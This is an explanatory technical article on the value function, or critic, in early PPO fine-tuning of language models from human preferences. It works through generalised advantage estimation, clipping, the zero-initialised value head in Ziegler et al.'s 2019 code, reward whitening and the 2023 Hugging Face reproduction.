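# The value function in early PPO fine-tuning of language models from human preferences, 2019 to 2022

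## How PPO trains a language model, and why it needs a value function

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give responses that people prefer. Human labellers compare responses to the same prompt, a neural network called the reward model learns to predict their choices, and a reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher. In the papers that established the method between 2019 and 2022, most of them from OpenAI, that algorithm was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which OpenAI researchers had published in 2017 and tested on simulated robots and video games.

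PPO trains a value function alongside the language model. The value function takes a partly written response and estimates how much reward the finished response will earn. During training, this estimate helps determine whether each token the model wrote becomes more or less likely, so a bad estimate can change those probabilities in the wrong direction. The value function isn't needed to generate text after training.

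### Text generation as a sequence of decisions

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To apply reinforcement learning, researchers treat each token as a decision in a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of acting in steps. If the prompt is $x$ and the response consists of the tokens $y_1,\dots,y_T$, then the state at step $t$ is all the text so far, $s_t=(x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$, and the action $a_t$ is the next token $y_t$. The policy $\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$ is the language model with parameters $\theta$, which gives each possible next token a probability. The next state is the old text with the new token added to the end, so the only randomness is in the choice of token.

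Rewards are much sparser here than in most video games, which pay out points as play goes on. A reward model gives one score to a finished response, so the reward $r_t$ is 0 at every token before the last, and $r_T=R(x,y)$. The formal set-up in *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) also allows a reward at each token. The early OpenAI papers made use of that freedom to charge the policy for drifting from a frozen copy of the starting model. Setting this charge (the KL penalty) aside, the return, meaning the sum of rewards from token $t$ to the end, is

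$$G_t=\sum_{k=t}^{T} r_k = R(x,y) \quad\text{for every } t.$$

Most reinforcement learning shrinks later rewards by a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), the OpenAI paper that brought PPO to this problem, set $\gamma=1$, and nearly everyone since has done the same. According to Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, this is because the score applies to the whole response, so discounting would give the early tokens less weight for no good reason. But *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that several implementations keep $\gamma$ slightly below 1 inside the advantage calculation described below, to reduce noise on long responses.

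*Back to Basics* (2024) argues that the whole response can be treated as a single action, because the text changes deterministically and the score arrives only at the end. Methods without a value function start from that view. PPO as the early papers used it instead treats each token as a separate action, so it has to solve the credit assignment problem of working out how much each token contributed to the final score.

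### The policy gradient and the baseline

Training aims to raise the expected score, $J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}[R(x,y)]$, where the average runs over prompts and over responses sampled from the policy. Ordinary gradient descent does not apply directly, because there is no slope to follow from the score back through a string of discrete random choices. The policy gradient gets round this with an identity from calculus, $\nabla p = p\,\nabla\log p$, which turns the gradient of an average into an average of gradients:

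$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} G_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\right].$$

The sum appears because the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. In practice one samples a response, scores it, and shifts the parameters so that each of its tokens becomes more likely in proportion to the return. (A negative return makes them less likely.)

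This estimate is correct on average but very noisy. Suppose the policy chooses between two tokens, A and B, each with probability one half, and one parameter, the log-odds of A, controls the choice. A leads to a score of 11 and B to a score of 10. The gradient of the log-probability is $+0.5$ for a sample of A and $-0.5$ for a sample of B. Multiplying by the scores gives 5.5 for A and $-5$ for B. The average is 0.25, which correctly favours A, but every sample is 5.25 away from it. If we subtract 10.5 from both scores, A gives $0.5\times0.5=0.25$ and B gives $-0.5\times-0.5=0.25$, so the average stays the same and the noise disappears.

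The number 10.5 is a baseline. Subtracting one never changes the average, whatever its size, provided that it does not depend on the token the policy is about to pick. For any baseline $b(s)$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[b(s)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big]=b(s)\,\nabla_\theta\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=b(s)\,\nabla_\theta 1=0,$$

because the probabilities always add up to 1. So a badly chosen baseline can leave the estimate noisy, or make it noisier, without biasing it. That is a forgiving property. PPO gives some of it up, as will become clear, when it uses the value function for more than a baseline.

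The simplest baseline is the average score over a batch of responses. Subtracting it removes any offset that all the scores share, but doesn't adjust for the prompt, and a mediocre answer to an easy question may score higher than an excellent answer to a hard one. It also can't separate a mistake at the tenth token from the thirty tokens that follow, which may be good choices given that mistake. A baseline that depends on the state, meaning the prompt and the tokens so far, can account for both the difficulty of the prompt and earlier mistakes in the response.

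### Value, advantage and GAE

The natural candidate is the return one should expect from the current state. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, give the definitions that the language-model papers inherited. For a policy $\pi$,

$$V^\pi(s_t)=\mathbb{E}[G_t\mid s_t],\qquad Q^\pi(s_t,a_t)=\mathbb{E}[G_t\mid s_t,a_t],\qquad A^\pi=Q^\pi-V^\pi.$$

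The value function $V$ is the average return over all the ways the current policy might finish the text. If the score can only be 0 or 1, the value can be read as the probability that the response will succeed. $Q$ is the same average return once the next token is fixed. The advantage, $A = Q - V$, measures how much better that token is than the policy's average choice at that point. Schulman and colleagues note that using the advantage as the multiplier in the policy gradient gives almost the lowest possible variance. With this multiplier, training makes better-than-average tokens more likely and worse-than-average ones less likely.

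Because adding a token to a text involves no chance, the formula becomes very simple for language models. $Q(s_t,a_t)$ is just $r_t+V(s_{t+1})$, and so

$$A(s_t,a_t)=r_t+V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t).$$

When the reward comes only at the end of a response, the advantage of a token in the middle is the change in value it causes. If a token raises the chance of success from 50 to 60 per cent, its advantage is 0.1. An exact value function would therefore solve the credit assignment problem.

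Nobody has an exact value function. What one has is a critic, a trained network that approximates it, and the question is how far to trust its output. Write $V$ from here on for the critic's estimate, and define the residual

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t),$$

with $V=0$ after the last token. Using $\delta_t$ alone as the advantage gives little noise, but any error in $V(s_{t+1})$ goes straight into the update as bias. The opposite approach waits for the real outcome and uses $G_t-V(s_t)$. There the critic serves only as a baseline, so its errors cannot bias the gradient, but all the randomness of the later tokens comes along with the outcome.

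Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) is a dial between the two. It averages over estimates that look one step ahead, two steps ahead and so on before falling back on the critic, with weights that shrink by a factor $\lambda$ per step. The average simplifies to

$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l=0}^{T-t}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}.$$

With $\lambda=0$, the advantage estimate is just $\delta_t$. With $\lambda=1$ and $\gamma=1$, the intermediate values cancel in pairs, and the estimate is $G_t-V(s_t)$. Schulman and colleagues considered bias more dangerous than noise, since it can lead an algorithm to a poor solution even with unlimited data, but they found that some bias was worth accepting to reduce noise. Their evidence came from simulated walking robots, with value networks of little more than ten thousand parameters.

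### A worked example

For example, a three-token response might earn rewards of 0, 0 and 1. The critic's value estimates before each token are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, and $\gamma=1$.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Value before the token | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Residual | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Advantage, λ = 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Advantage, λ = 0.95 | 0.4705 | 0.39 | 0.2 |
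| Advantage, λ = 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The calculation runs backwards. The last token has advantage $1-0.8=0.2$ whatever the setting. With $\lambda=0.95$, token 2 gets $0.2+0.95\times0.2=0.39$, and token 1 gets $0.1+0.95\times0.39=0.4705$.

The figures for 0.95 and 1 look nearly alike, but they come about differently. With $\lambda=1$ each advantage is the actual score minus the value at that token, so for token 1 the critic's later opinions (0.6 and 0.8) play no part. With $\lambda=0.95$, writing out the sum for token 1 gives

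$$\hat A_1=-V(s_1)+0.05\,V(s_2)+0.0475\,V(s_3)+0.9025\,R.$$

Setting $\lambda=0.95$ moves just under a tenth of the weight from the real score to the critic's later estimates. Those estimates were lower than the final score of 1, so the advantage is slightly smaller, which in effect treats a little of the success as luck. Had the same response scored 0, token 1 would have received an advantage of $-0.5$ with $\lambda=1$ and $-0.432$ with $\lambda=0.95$. The gap between token 1's advantages for a good and a bad outcome therefore shrinks from 1 to 0.9025, which reduces the variance.

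A lower $\lambda$ makes the advantages more sensitive to the critic's errors. Suppose the critic had put the value before token 3 at 0.2 instead of 0.8. With $\lambda=0$, token 2 would have an advantage of $-0.4$, and PPO would make a good token less likely. With $\lambda=0.95$, the advantage of token 2 would fall only from 0.39 to 0.36, because the error enters twice with opposite signs and mostly cancels. With $\lambda=1$, it would stay at 0.4.

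The difference between $\lambda=0.95$ and $\lambda=1$ is small over three tokens but grows with the length of the response. The real score has a weight of $\lambda^{T-1}$ in the advantage of the first token. For the 24-token continuations in Ziegler and colleagues' style tasks, $\lambda=0.95$ would reduce that weight to about 0.31. For a response of 100 tokens it would be under 1 per cent, and nearly all the information about the outcome in the first token's advantage would come through the critic. At that length the value function does much more than reduce noise, and its design matters a great deal.

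The critic still matters when $\lambda=1$. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *TPPO* that the advantages of neighbouring tokens then differ by exactly the change in estimated value. In the example, $0.5-0.4$ equals $0.6-0.5$. The score sets the general level for the whole response, and the critic alone determines which tokens get more credit than others. To test how well it does this, Wang and colleagues took language models in training on mathematics problems, stopped responses at several points, had the policy finish each one many times, and used the success rate as a measure of the true value. The critic's estimates moved in the same direction as the true value about half the time, no better than chance, and the agreement fell from 50.3 to 45.9 per cent over training. In one response, a false claim lowered the chance of success by 0.99, while the critic's estimate rose slightly.

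That result casts doubt on whether PPO assigns credit token by token. But it comes from long chains of reasoning with a right-or-wrong reward, and may not carry over to the short summaries and continuations of 2019 to 2022. A critic that gets the direction of small changes wrong can also still be a useful baseline if its predictions separate easy prompts from hard ones.

### PPO's two losses

The policy gradient formula holds for responses that the current policy wrote. After one update the policy has changed and, strictly, the old responses are out of date. Generating text is slow, so it is tempting to take several steps on the same batch, but doing this with the plain policy gradient often leads to destructively large updates. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, proposed a cheap safeguard. Let $p_t$ be the probability that the policy, with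 its current parameters $\theta$, gives to a token in the batch, let $p_t^{\text{old}}$ be the token's probability when the old policy wrote it, and let $\rho_t=p_t/p_t^{\text{old}}$ be the ratio of the two. Let $\bar\rho_t$ be the clipped ratio, which equals $\rho_t$ inside the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$ and the nearer limit outside it, with $\epsilon$ typically 0.2. PPO maximises

$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t\hat A_t,\ \bar\rho_t\hat A_t\big)\Big].$$

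Say a token had probability 0.10 and a positive advantage. Updates push its probability up until it reaches 0.12, where the ratio is 1.2 and the objective goes flat, so this token gives no further push. For a negative advantage the push stops at 0.08. The minimum makes the rule one-sided: if other updates have carried the probability in the wrong direction, the gradient stays on and can bring it back.

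The original evidence for clipping comes from seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best run gets 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, the best setting of a penalty on policy change averaged 0.74, and using neither averaged $-0.39$. The policies were networks with two hidden layers of 64 units. Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to a language model with 774 million parameters, making four passes over each batch of responses.

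Clipping limits how far one batch can move the policy, but it does not correct errors in the advantage estimates $\hat A_t$. If the estimates are wrong, the policy repeatedly moves a limited distance in a wrong direction. The clipped objective can use advantages from any source, and later methods compute them without a critic, but PPO as published, and as the early language-model papers used it, gets them from a learned value function.

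The second loss trains that function. It is a squared error,

$$L^{\text{VF}}_t=\big(V(s_t)-V_t^{\text{targ}}\big)^2,$$

where the target is an estimate of the return from that point. The common choice with GAE is the advantage plus the old value. In the three-token example the targets would be 0.9705, 0.99 and 1 with $\lambda=0.95$, and 1 at every token with $\lambda=1$. Some implementations add a clip here too, as Lambert's sample code does, so that the estimate cannot move far from its previous figure in one round.

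The critic can be trained towards a value of 1 at every token of a response, even when the true values differ, because the loss averages over many responses. Many responses pass through similar states, some end well and others badly, and the prediction with the smallest squared error is the average outcome. But a language model almost never writes the same forty tokens twice, so each long prefix comes with a single outcome, and the critic has to generalise from other texts that resemble it. A critic's knowledge of language, and so its size and starting point, therefore plausibly affects how well it learns. Despite this difficulty, squared error has lasted, and *Start Classifying* (2026), which proposes to replace it, still describes it as the typical way to train a critic for a language model.

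The two losses may or may not act on the same parameters. When the policy and the critic share layers, PPO maximises a combination,

$$L^{\text{CLIP}}-c_1L^{\text{VF}}+c_2S,$$

where $S$ is an optional bonus for keeping the policy's choices varied, and $c_1$ sets how hard the value loss pulls on the shared layers. When they are separate networks, $c_1$ has no effect on the policy. Schulman and colleagues kept them separate in the robot experiments, but they counted it as a merit of PPO that sharing was possible at all. Its predecessor, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), was not compatible with shared parameters.

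### Reward model, value function, value head

Three terms in this field are easy to confuse, partly because the networks behind them can look almost identical. *Reasoning Language Models* (2025) notes that authors often mix up reward models and value models, or use one name for the other.

The reward model scores finished text. To build one, engineers take a pretrained language model, remove the layer that outputs token probabilities, and put in its place a linear layer that outputs a single number, which they read off at the last token. They then train it on human choices. If labellers preferred response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ for prompt $x$, the loss is

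$$L(\psi)=-\log\sigma\big(r_\psi(x,y_w)-r_\psi(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. This is the Bradley–Terry model, a close relative of the Elo ratings in chess: the gap between two scores predicts how often people will prefer one response to the other. Ziegler and colleagues asked labellers to pick the best of four, and used the natural extension $-\log\big(e^{r(x,y_b)}/\sum_i e^{r(x,y_i)}\big)$, where $y_b$ is the winner. With two options it is the same formula.

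This loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score doesn't change it. Ziegler and colleagues shifted and scaled the scores to have mean 0 and variance 1 on text from the starting model. A baseline can remove an arbitrary offset, but the critic has to learn the offset first. Until then, every advantage is off by roughly the same amount.

The reward model normally stays frozen while PPO runs, except during online data collection, when labellers keep judging new samples from the changing policy. Ziegler and colleagues retrained the reward model 19 times in such runs.

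The value of an unfinished text is the score it can be expected to receive once the current policy completes it, so it depends on the policy as well as the text. Suppose the policy completes a prefix successfully half the time, with a score of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The prefix has a value of 0.5. If training raises the success rate to 70%, the value rises to 0.7, although neither the prefix nor the reward model has changed. The critic, which estimates these values, therefore has to keep updating for as long as the policy keeps learning. Its training targets come from the reward model's scores on the policy's own samples, and humans never label values directly.

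A value head is the output layer that turns a transformer's internal state at each token into one number, the value estimate. It can sit on top of the policy's own layers, which then form a shared trunk, or on a separate transformer, called a value network. Writers also use these terms loosely, and some describe only the separate design. Lambert describes the value function in PPO as an additional copy of the model. Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, likewise count four models that have to work together in a PPO run: the policy, the value model, the reward model and the reference model, which is the frozen copy against which the KL penalty measures drift.

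A value network and a reward model can share the same architecture, which outputs a single number at each token. They differ in which of those numbers are trained. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes the standard recipe for a reward model, which applies the loss only to the output at the final token and discards the rest. The reward model still outputs a number halfway through a response, but nothing in its training makes that number a forecast of the final score.

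### Where the parts came from

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a joint project of OpenAI and DeepMind, introduced learning a reward from comparisons to deep reinforcement learning. People watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and picked the one in which better things happened. A network learned to predict their choices using the comparison loss above, applied to the sum of its predicted rewards over each clip. At the same time, a reinforcement learning algorithm trained the policy on those rewards. With 700 human comparisons, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward across eight robot tasks. On Atari, with 5,500 comparisons, the results were mixed. About 900 comparisons, less than an hour's work, taught a one-legged robot to do backflips, a behaviour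 for which nobody had a ready-made reward function.

Two findings from that paper shaped the later work on language. First, asking for comparisons worked better than asking for scores because people gave comparisons more consistently. On the robot tasks, the reward network also learned better from comparisons, though on Atari neither format was consistently better. Second, a reward model trained only on early behaviour could fail badly. One Pong player learned to avoid losing points without trying to win any, which led to endless rallies. Such failures prompted interest in collecting labels throughout training.

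That paper used TRPO for the robots and advantage actor-critic (A2C) for Atari. PPO was published the following month. Across 49 Atari games, PPO had the highest average reward over all of training in 30, against 18 for a rival named ACER, but ACER performed best at the end of training in 28 games, against 19 for PPO. Schulman and colleagues argued for PPO largely on its simplicity, since it required changing only a few lines of an ordinary policy gradient program.

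In Christiano and colleagues' setting, people judged clips of a second or two and the reward network gave a reward at every time step, so much of the credit assignment was done before reinforcement learning began. In the later work on language models, the labeller judges a whole response and the reward model returns a single score, so the critic, or value function, has to spread that score over the tokens.

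Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, developed a learned reward for text at the same time as the OpenAI group, but independently. News summarisation systems were then commonly trained on ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference summary. Böhm and colleagues compared ROUGE with existing human ratings of 2,500 summaries of 500 articles and found rank correlations of only about 0.26 to 0.29. They trained a small network on those ratings, on top of the frozen language encoder BERT, and raised the correlation to 0.505. Converting the ratings into pairwise preferences worked better than predicting them directly, in line with the findings on robots. They then used the learned reward to train two summarisers. In a test on 30 articles, five readers gave the extractive system, which copies sentences from the article, an average of 2.52 on a three-point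 scale, against 2.27 for the better of two earlier systems. The other system also rewrites sentences, and in a test on 20 articles its score rose from 1.75 to 2.20 when the learned reward replaced ROUGE. The samples were small, but both differences were statistically significant.

Neither summariser used PPO, and both used reinforcement learning to choose whole sentences, whereas a language model chooses tokens. One still had a network that served as a value function, though it wasn't called that. The network estimated the "quality and potential" of a draft summary, and the summariser used these estimates to pick the next sentence. It received the learned reward only when the draft was complete. Estimating value is far easier with a few dozen candidate sentences and a handful of steps than in token-by-token generation.

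Ziegler and colleagues, who cite this as concurrent work, said they were interested in learning from human feedback more generally and at a larger computational scale. They fine-tuned both the reward model and the policy from a large pretrained language model, using PPO to train the policy.

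## A value head on the policy's own network: Ziegler et al., 2019

Ziegler and colleagues used the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. It has 36 layers and represents each token as a list of 1,280 numbers. They added a value function of 1,281 parameters on top so that the model could act as both actor and critic. The details of this addition come from the code they released with the paper, which doesn't mention it.

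### Four tasks, two million episodes

Two of the four tasks were about style. The model read 32 to 64 tokens from a book and wrote 24 more, which were meant to be positive and happy in one task and vividly descriptive in the other. In the remaining two tasks, the model summarised Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset) and news articles (CNN/Daily Mail) in up to 75 tokens. Labellers working through the company Scale AI picked the best of four responses.

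Each PPO run used 2 million episodes, where an episode is one prompt with one response. The style tasks used batches of 1,024 episodes, so each run had about 1,950 batches and, with four passes over each batch, about 7,800 updates. The summarisation runs used batches of 512, so they had twice as many updates.

The style tasks needed few labels. With 5,000 labels, the trained model beat the starting model on 88% of excerpts for sentiment and 86% for descriptiveness, by majority vote of three labellers. Training on 20,000 labels was hardly better, since the 5,000-label model won 48% and 47% of comparisons with the 20,000-label model. The 5,000-label model also won 77% of comparisons with a model that had learned from an automatic sentiment classifier instead of from people.

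Summarisation took 60,000 labels. Labellers preferred the model's summaries to the human-written reference summaries 96% of the time on TL;DR and 84% on CNN/Daily Mail. But the model had mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which it did 71% of the time on TL;DR and 98% on CNN/Daily Mail. Labellers preferred the first three sentences of the source to the model's summaries in 55% of comparisons on TL;DR and 60% on CNN/Daily Mail. Copied sentences are usually true, and a labeller can check them quickly. OpenAI said in its announcement, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), that it had only asked labellers to ensure accuracy.

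Those comparisons are better evidence about the labels than about the value function. PPO evidently learned to produce text that the reward model scored highly, which in summarisation meant copying. In an experiment that comes closer to isolating the reinforcement learning, Ziegler and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on a known reward, the output of a sentiment classifier, instead of human labels. For a known reward and a given KL penalty, the best policy has a simple formula, so they could estimate its reward by sampling many continuations from the starting model and reweighting them. After 2 million episodes PPO was still well short of that optimum, though longer training closed most of the gap.

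A better critic or a different learning rate might have closed it sooner, but the paper has no experiment that separates the two. Results also varied widely between runs, and it is not possible to say how much a noisy critic contributed to that. One descriptiveness model, trained with 2,500 labels, did badly, which Ziegler and colleagues attributed to randomness in the reinforcement learning.

### The value head in the released code

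Ziegler and colleagues never describe their value function. They write that they used PPO2, a version of PPO from OpenAI's Baselines library, with default values for every parameter they don't list. Their released code fills the gap, although it works only with the 124-million-parameter model. In 2023 Shengyi Huang, Tianlin Liu and Leandro von Werra went through that code and listed its undocumented choices in Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023). (Hugging Face is a company that distributes open AI models and software.)

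The value function is one linear layer on the policy's own network:

$$V(s_t)=w\cdot h_t+b.$$

Here $h_t$ is the final hidden state, the list of numbers that the policy's last layer produces after reading the prompt and the first $t-1$ tokens of the response. The policy computes its probabilities for token $t$ from the same list. In the 774-million-parameter model, $w$ has 1,280 entries and $b$ is a single number. Any other information the critic needs about language or the prompt must already be in $h_t$ or be added to it during training.

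The value head adds almost no computation. As the policy generates a response, the forward pass that computes the next-token probabilities also computes the value of the text so far. A separate value network of the same size would need a second pass through 36 layers and memory for another 774 million parameters, along with the running averages that the optimiser keeps for each of them.

The drawback is that the value loss now sends its gradient all the way down through the shared trunk. In the released code, this loss is

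$$L^{\text{VF}}=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\max\big((V-V^{\text{targ}})^2,\ (V^{\text{clip}}-V^{\text{targ}})^2\big)\Big],$$

where $V^{\text{clip}}$ is the new estimate, held to within a fixed distance of the estimate the critic made when the policy wrote the response. As in the policy objective, the loss goes flat once an estimate has moved far enough towards its target. PPO2 clips in the same way.

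The coefficient $c_1$, in the notation of the PPO paper, sets the weight of the value loss. In the Baselines library, *ppo2.py* sets it to 0.5 by default, with $\lambda=0.95$ for GAE and a clipping range of 0.2. If "default values" is meant literally, these were the settings used in 2019. That is very probably true of $\lambda$, but the coefficient in the released code was more likely 0.1. The evidence is indirect. PyTorch's documentation for *PPOLoss*, a loss function in the fine-tuning library torchtune, cites PPO2 and the 2023 reproduction's training script as its models, and the function's defaults are a coefficient of 0.1 and a value clipping range of 0.2. A smaller coefficient makes sense for a shared trunk because it leaves more of the network's capacity to the policy, but Ziegler and colleagues report no experiments with different values.

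### What happens when the head starts at zero

Training starts with $w$ and $b$ both set to zero. The reward model's head instead starts with random weights, whose standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{1281}\approx0.028$ for the larger model. Neither the paper nor the 2023 write-up gives a reason for the zeros, but their effects follow from the formulas.

The first value estimate is 0 for every text. Each residual $\delta_t$ therefore reduces to the reward $r_t$, and with $\gamma=1$ the advantage is

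$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l=0}^{T-t}\lambda^l\,r_{t+l}.$$

In the first batch, the policy is identical to the reference model, so the KL penalty is 0 and the only reward is the score $R$ at the end. The advantage estimate is then $\hat A_t=\lambda^{T-t}R$. In a 24-token continuation with $\lambda=0.95$, the last token has an advantage of $R$, the twelfth $0.54R$ and the first $0.31R$. In a 75-token summary, the first token has an advantage of $0.02R$.

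Ziegler and colleagues set the discount factor to 1, but the early updates still discount the score for earlier tokens. GAE moves some weight from the real score to the critic's later estimates, and that weight is lost while those estimates are 0. The updates make every token in a response more likely if the score is positive and less likely if it is negative, and they change the later tokens most. In the earlier example of a three-token response with a score of 1, the advantages would be 0.9025, 0.95 and 1, rising towards the end, whereas they fell with the trained critic.

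In the style tasks, the weighting can give the largest advantages early in training to tokens that don't affect the score. Before scoring a continuation, the code cuts the text at the first full stop from about the sixteenth token onwards, but it still assigns the score to token 24. Any tokens after the cut are therefore the closest to the score. This adds noise but not bias, because good and bad scores follow such tokens equally often. A trained critic would remove most of the noise, because the score is settled once the full stop has appeared, so the value should stay level and the leftover tokens should have advantages near 0.

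Zero is also a sensible first estimate, since the reward model is normalised to give text from the starting model a mean score of zero. It isn't exactly right, because continuations without a full stop in the final part received a fixed score of −1, regardless of the reward model's output. Still, a head with random weights would have started with estimates that varied arbitrarily between texts. With $\lambda$ below 1, some of that noise would have biased the policy's updates.

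The third effect concerns the shared trunk. For a single token, leaving out the clip, the gradients of the value loss are

$$\frac{\partial L^{\text{VF}}}{\partial w}=(V-V^{\text{targ}})\,h_t,\qquad \frac{\partial L^{\text{VF}}}{\partial h_t}=(V-V^{\text{targ}})\,w.$$

The first gradient is not zero, so the head can learn. The second gradient carries the value loss to the layers below, and it is zero when $w=0$. So in the first update, the value loss changes only the head, and all changes to the trunk come from the policy loss.

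Strictly, the value head has no effect on the trunk only in the first of 7,800 updates, because by the second pass over the first batch $w$ has moved slightly from zero. Adam, the optimiser that Ziegler and colleagues used, changes each weight on its first step by at most about the learning rate, which was $1.41\times10^{-5}$ in the style tasks, some 2,000 times smaller than the random weights in the reward model's head. The value head's effect on the trunk is proportional to $w$, so it grows gradually while the head learns to read existing features. A random head would have sent error signals through arbitrary weights from the first update, into layers that the policy relies on to write coherent text. Protecting those layers would be a good reason to start from zero, but no experiment in the paper compares the two starts, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

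### Whitening and the scale of the targets

The released code also rescales two quantities in every batch with a function called `whiten`, which subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. The code makes no further adjustment to the advantages, so they always have mean 0 and variance 1. Subtracting the mean acts as a simple baseline even when the critic has learned nothing. If every response in a batch scores well, training still makes the below-average ones less likely.

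When the code whitens the rewards, it adds the original mean back after dividing by the standard deviation. It whitens them before computing the advantages, so the critic learns to predict whitened rewards rather than the reward model's scores. If the scores in a batch have mean 0 and variance 1, and we ignore the KL penalty, each 24-token continuation has 23 rewards of 0 and one score. The variance over all tokens is then $1/24$ and the standard deviation is about 0.204, so whitening multiplies every score by 4.9. For 75-token summaries, the factor would be 8.7.

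Adding back the mean has a stranger effect once the policy has improved. If the average score has risen to 2 and the variance is still 1, the standard deviation over all tokens is about 0.449, and the rewards for an average response change as follows.

| | Each of tokens 1 to 23 | Token 24 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before whitening | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| After whitening | −0.10 | 4.35 | 2 |

The total stays at 2, but whitening has added a small penalty at every token and a larger reward at the end. The critic must now predict about 2 at the start of the response and 4.35 just before the last token, a rise unrelated to the text. The scale has also changed, since an extra point of score now adds 2.2 to the return instead of 4.9. A critic can probably learn both fairly easily, the first from a token's position and the second by tracking changes across batches. But its targets still change even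 when the reward model is frozen and the true quality of a text stays the same.

Most of the rescaling cancels before it reaches the policy, because the code whitens the advantages afterwards. The rescaling mainly affects the value loss. With a clipping range of 0.2, a token's own loss stops pushing its value estimate once the estimate has moved by 0.2 in one batch. Suppose the critic had to learn that a certain kind of prompt was worth one point more than average, which is 4.9 after whitening at the start of training. This would take around 25 batches, unless updates from other tokens moved the estimate further. A run of some 1,950 batches is long enough for that, but the limit slows the critic early in training.

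Online data collection could also have made the critic harder to train, because each retraining of the reward model started from a new random head and could have changed the scale of its scores. Normalisation kept the scales comparable, so the critic only had to adjust to changes in how the reward model scored samples relative to one another.

### Sharing with the reward model failed

Ziegler and colleagues tried to combine the reward model and the policy in a single network with two heads. Reinforcement learning might then have improved the reward model's representation of the task, a reward model that improved along with the policy would be harder to exploit, and sharing would have saved a forward pass. A quick reader could mistake their discussion of this attempt for a conclusion about whether the value head should share parameters with the policy.

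Ziegler et al. tried several times to share layers between the reward model and the policy, but could not make it work. They attributed the failure to an imbalance in the data, with at most 60,000 labels for the reward model and 2 million episodes for the policy. Keeping the reward model accurate while policy training changed the shared layers required many passes over the labels, which made the reward model overfit. They therefore used two separate networks.

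A value head does not have this problem. Its targets come from the episodes, one for every token, or 48 million over a style run, so the critic always has as much data as the policy. The failure is therefore not evidence for or against sharing a trunk with the critic, and Ziegler and colleagues do not report a comparison between their value head and a separate value network. OpenAI ran that comparison for its next paper on summarisation, in 2020.

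### The 2023 reproduction

The 2019 code was hard to run four years later. Hugging Face reports that it needed an old version of TensorFlow and a machine with eight 32-gigabyte V100 GPUs, which only Amazon's cloud service offered. Some of OpenAI's datasets were corrupted or missing, so Huang, Liu and von Werra substituted similar ones. They then rewrote the program in PyTorch, which most researchers now use, and compared the two versions.

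On the style tasks the learning curves were nearly identical. The comparison, documented in the new code's repository, *lm-human-preference-details* by the GitHub user vwxyzjn, used the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, the original hyperparameters and ten random seeds for each task. The repository also has plots for both programs of the value loss, the mean value estimate, its error, the share of estimates that hit the clip, and the mean and variance of the returns. A mistake about the value head would probably have shown up in these plots, so the comparison is good evidence that the description of the head given above is correct. It does not show that the design is a good one, because the new code was written to copy every choice, not to test alternatives.

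To get the curves to match, they had to track down a difference in the optimiser. Adam divides the average gradient for each parameter by the square root of its average squared gradient, plus a small constant $\epsilon$. That constant matters most for parameters with tiny gradients, where it keeps the steps small. TensorFlow adds $\epsilon$ as it stands. PyTorch places it elsewhere in the formula, which amounts to adding

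$$\epsilon\sqrt{1-\beta_2^{\,t}}$$

at update $t$, where $\beta_2$ sets how slowly the average of squared gradients changes. With the usual $\beta_2=0.999$ and $\epsilon=10^{-5}$, the constant in effect is about $3\times10^{-7}$ on the first update, roughly a thirtieth of TensorFlow's, and it approaches $10^{-5}$ only after a few thousand updates. So PyTorch takes larger steps early in training. Huang, Liu and von Werra measured the consequences after two epochs, using the same prompts, responses and rewards each time. The last column is their own version of Adam, written to follow TensorFlow's formula.

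| | OpenAI's code (TensorFlow) | PyTorch's Adam | TensorFlow-style Adam in PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the policy (approximate KL divergence) | 0.00037 | 0.00237 | 0.00037 |
| Share of tokens that hit PPO's clip | 0.46% | 2.02% | 0.52% |
| Largest probability ratio | 1.23 | 1.81 | 1.25 |
| Smallest probability ratio | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.73 |

With PyTorch's version, the policy had moved about six times as far. This made little difference to the final performance of the smallest GPT-2. It made training less stable for GPT-2 XL, the largest version, and in one sentiment run the divergence from the reference model rose to 17.5, although the program was adjusting the KL penalty to aim for 6. Large early steps are badly timed for a critic that starts at zero, because it has learned least at that point and the advantages are at their crudest.

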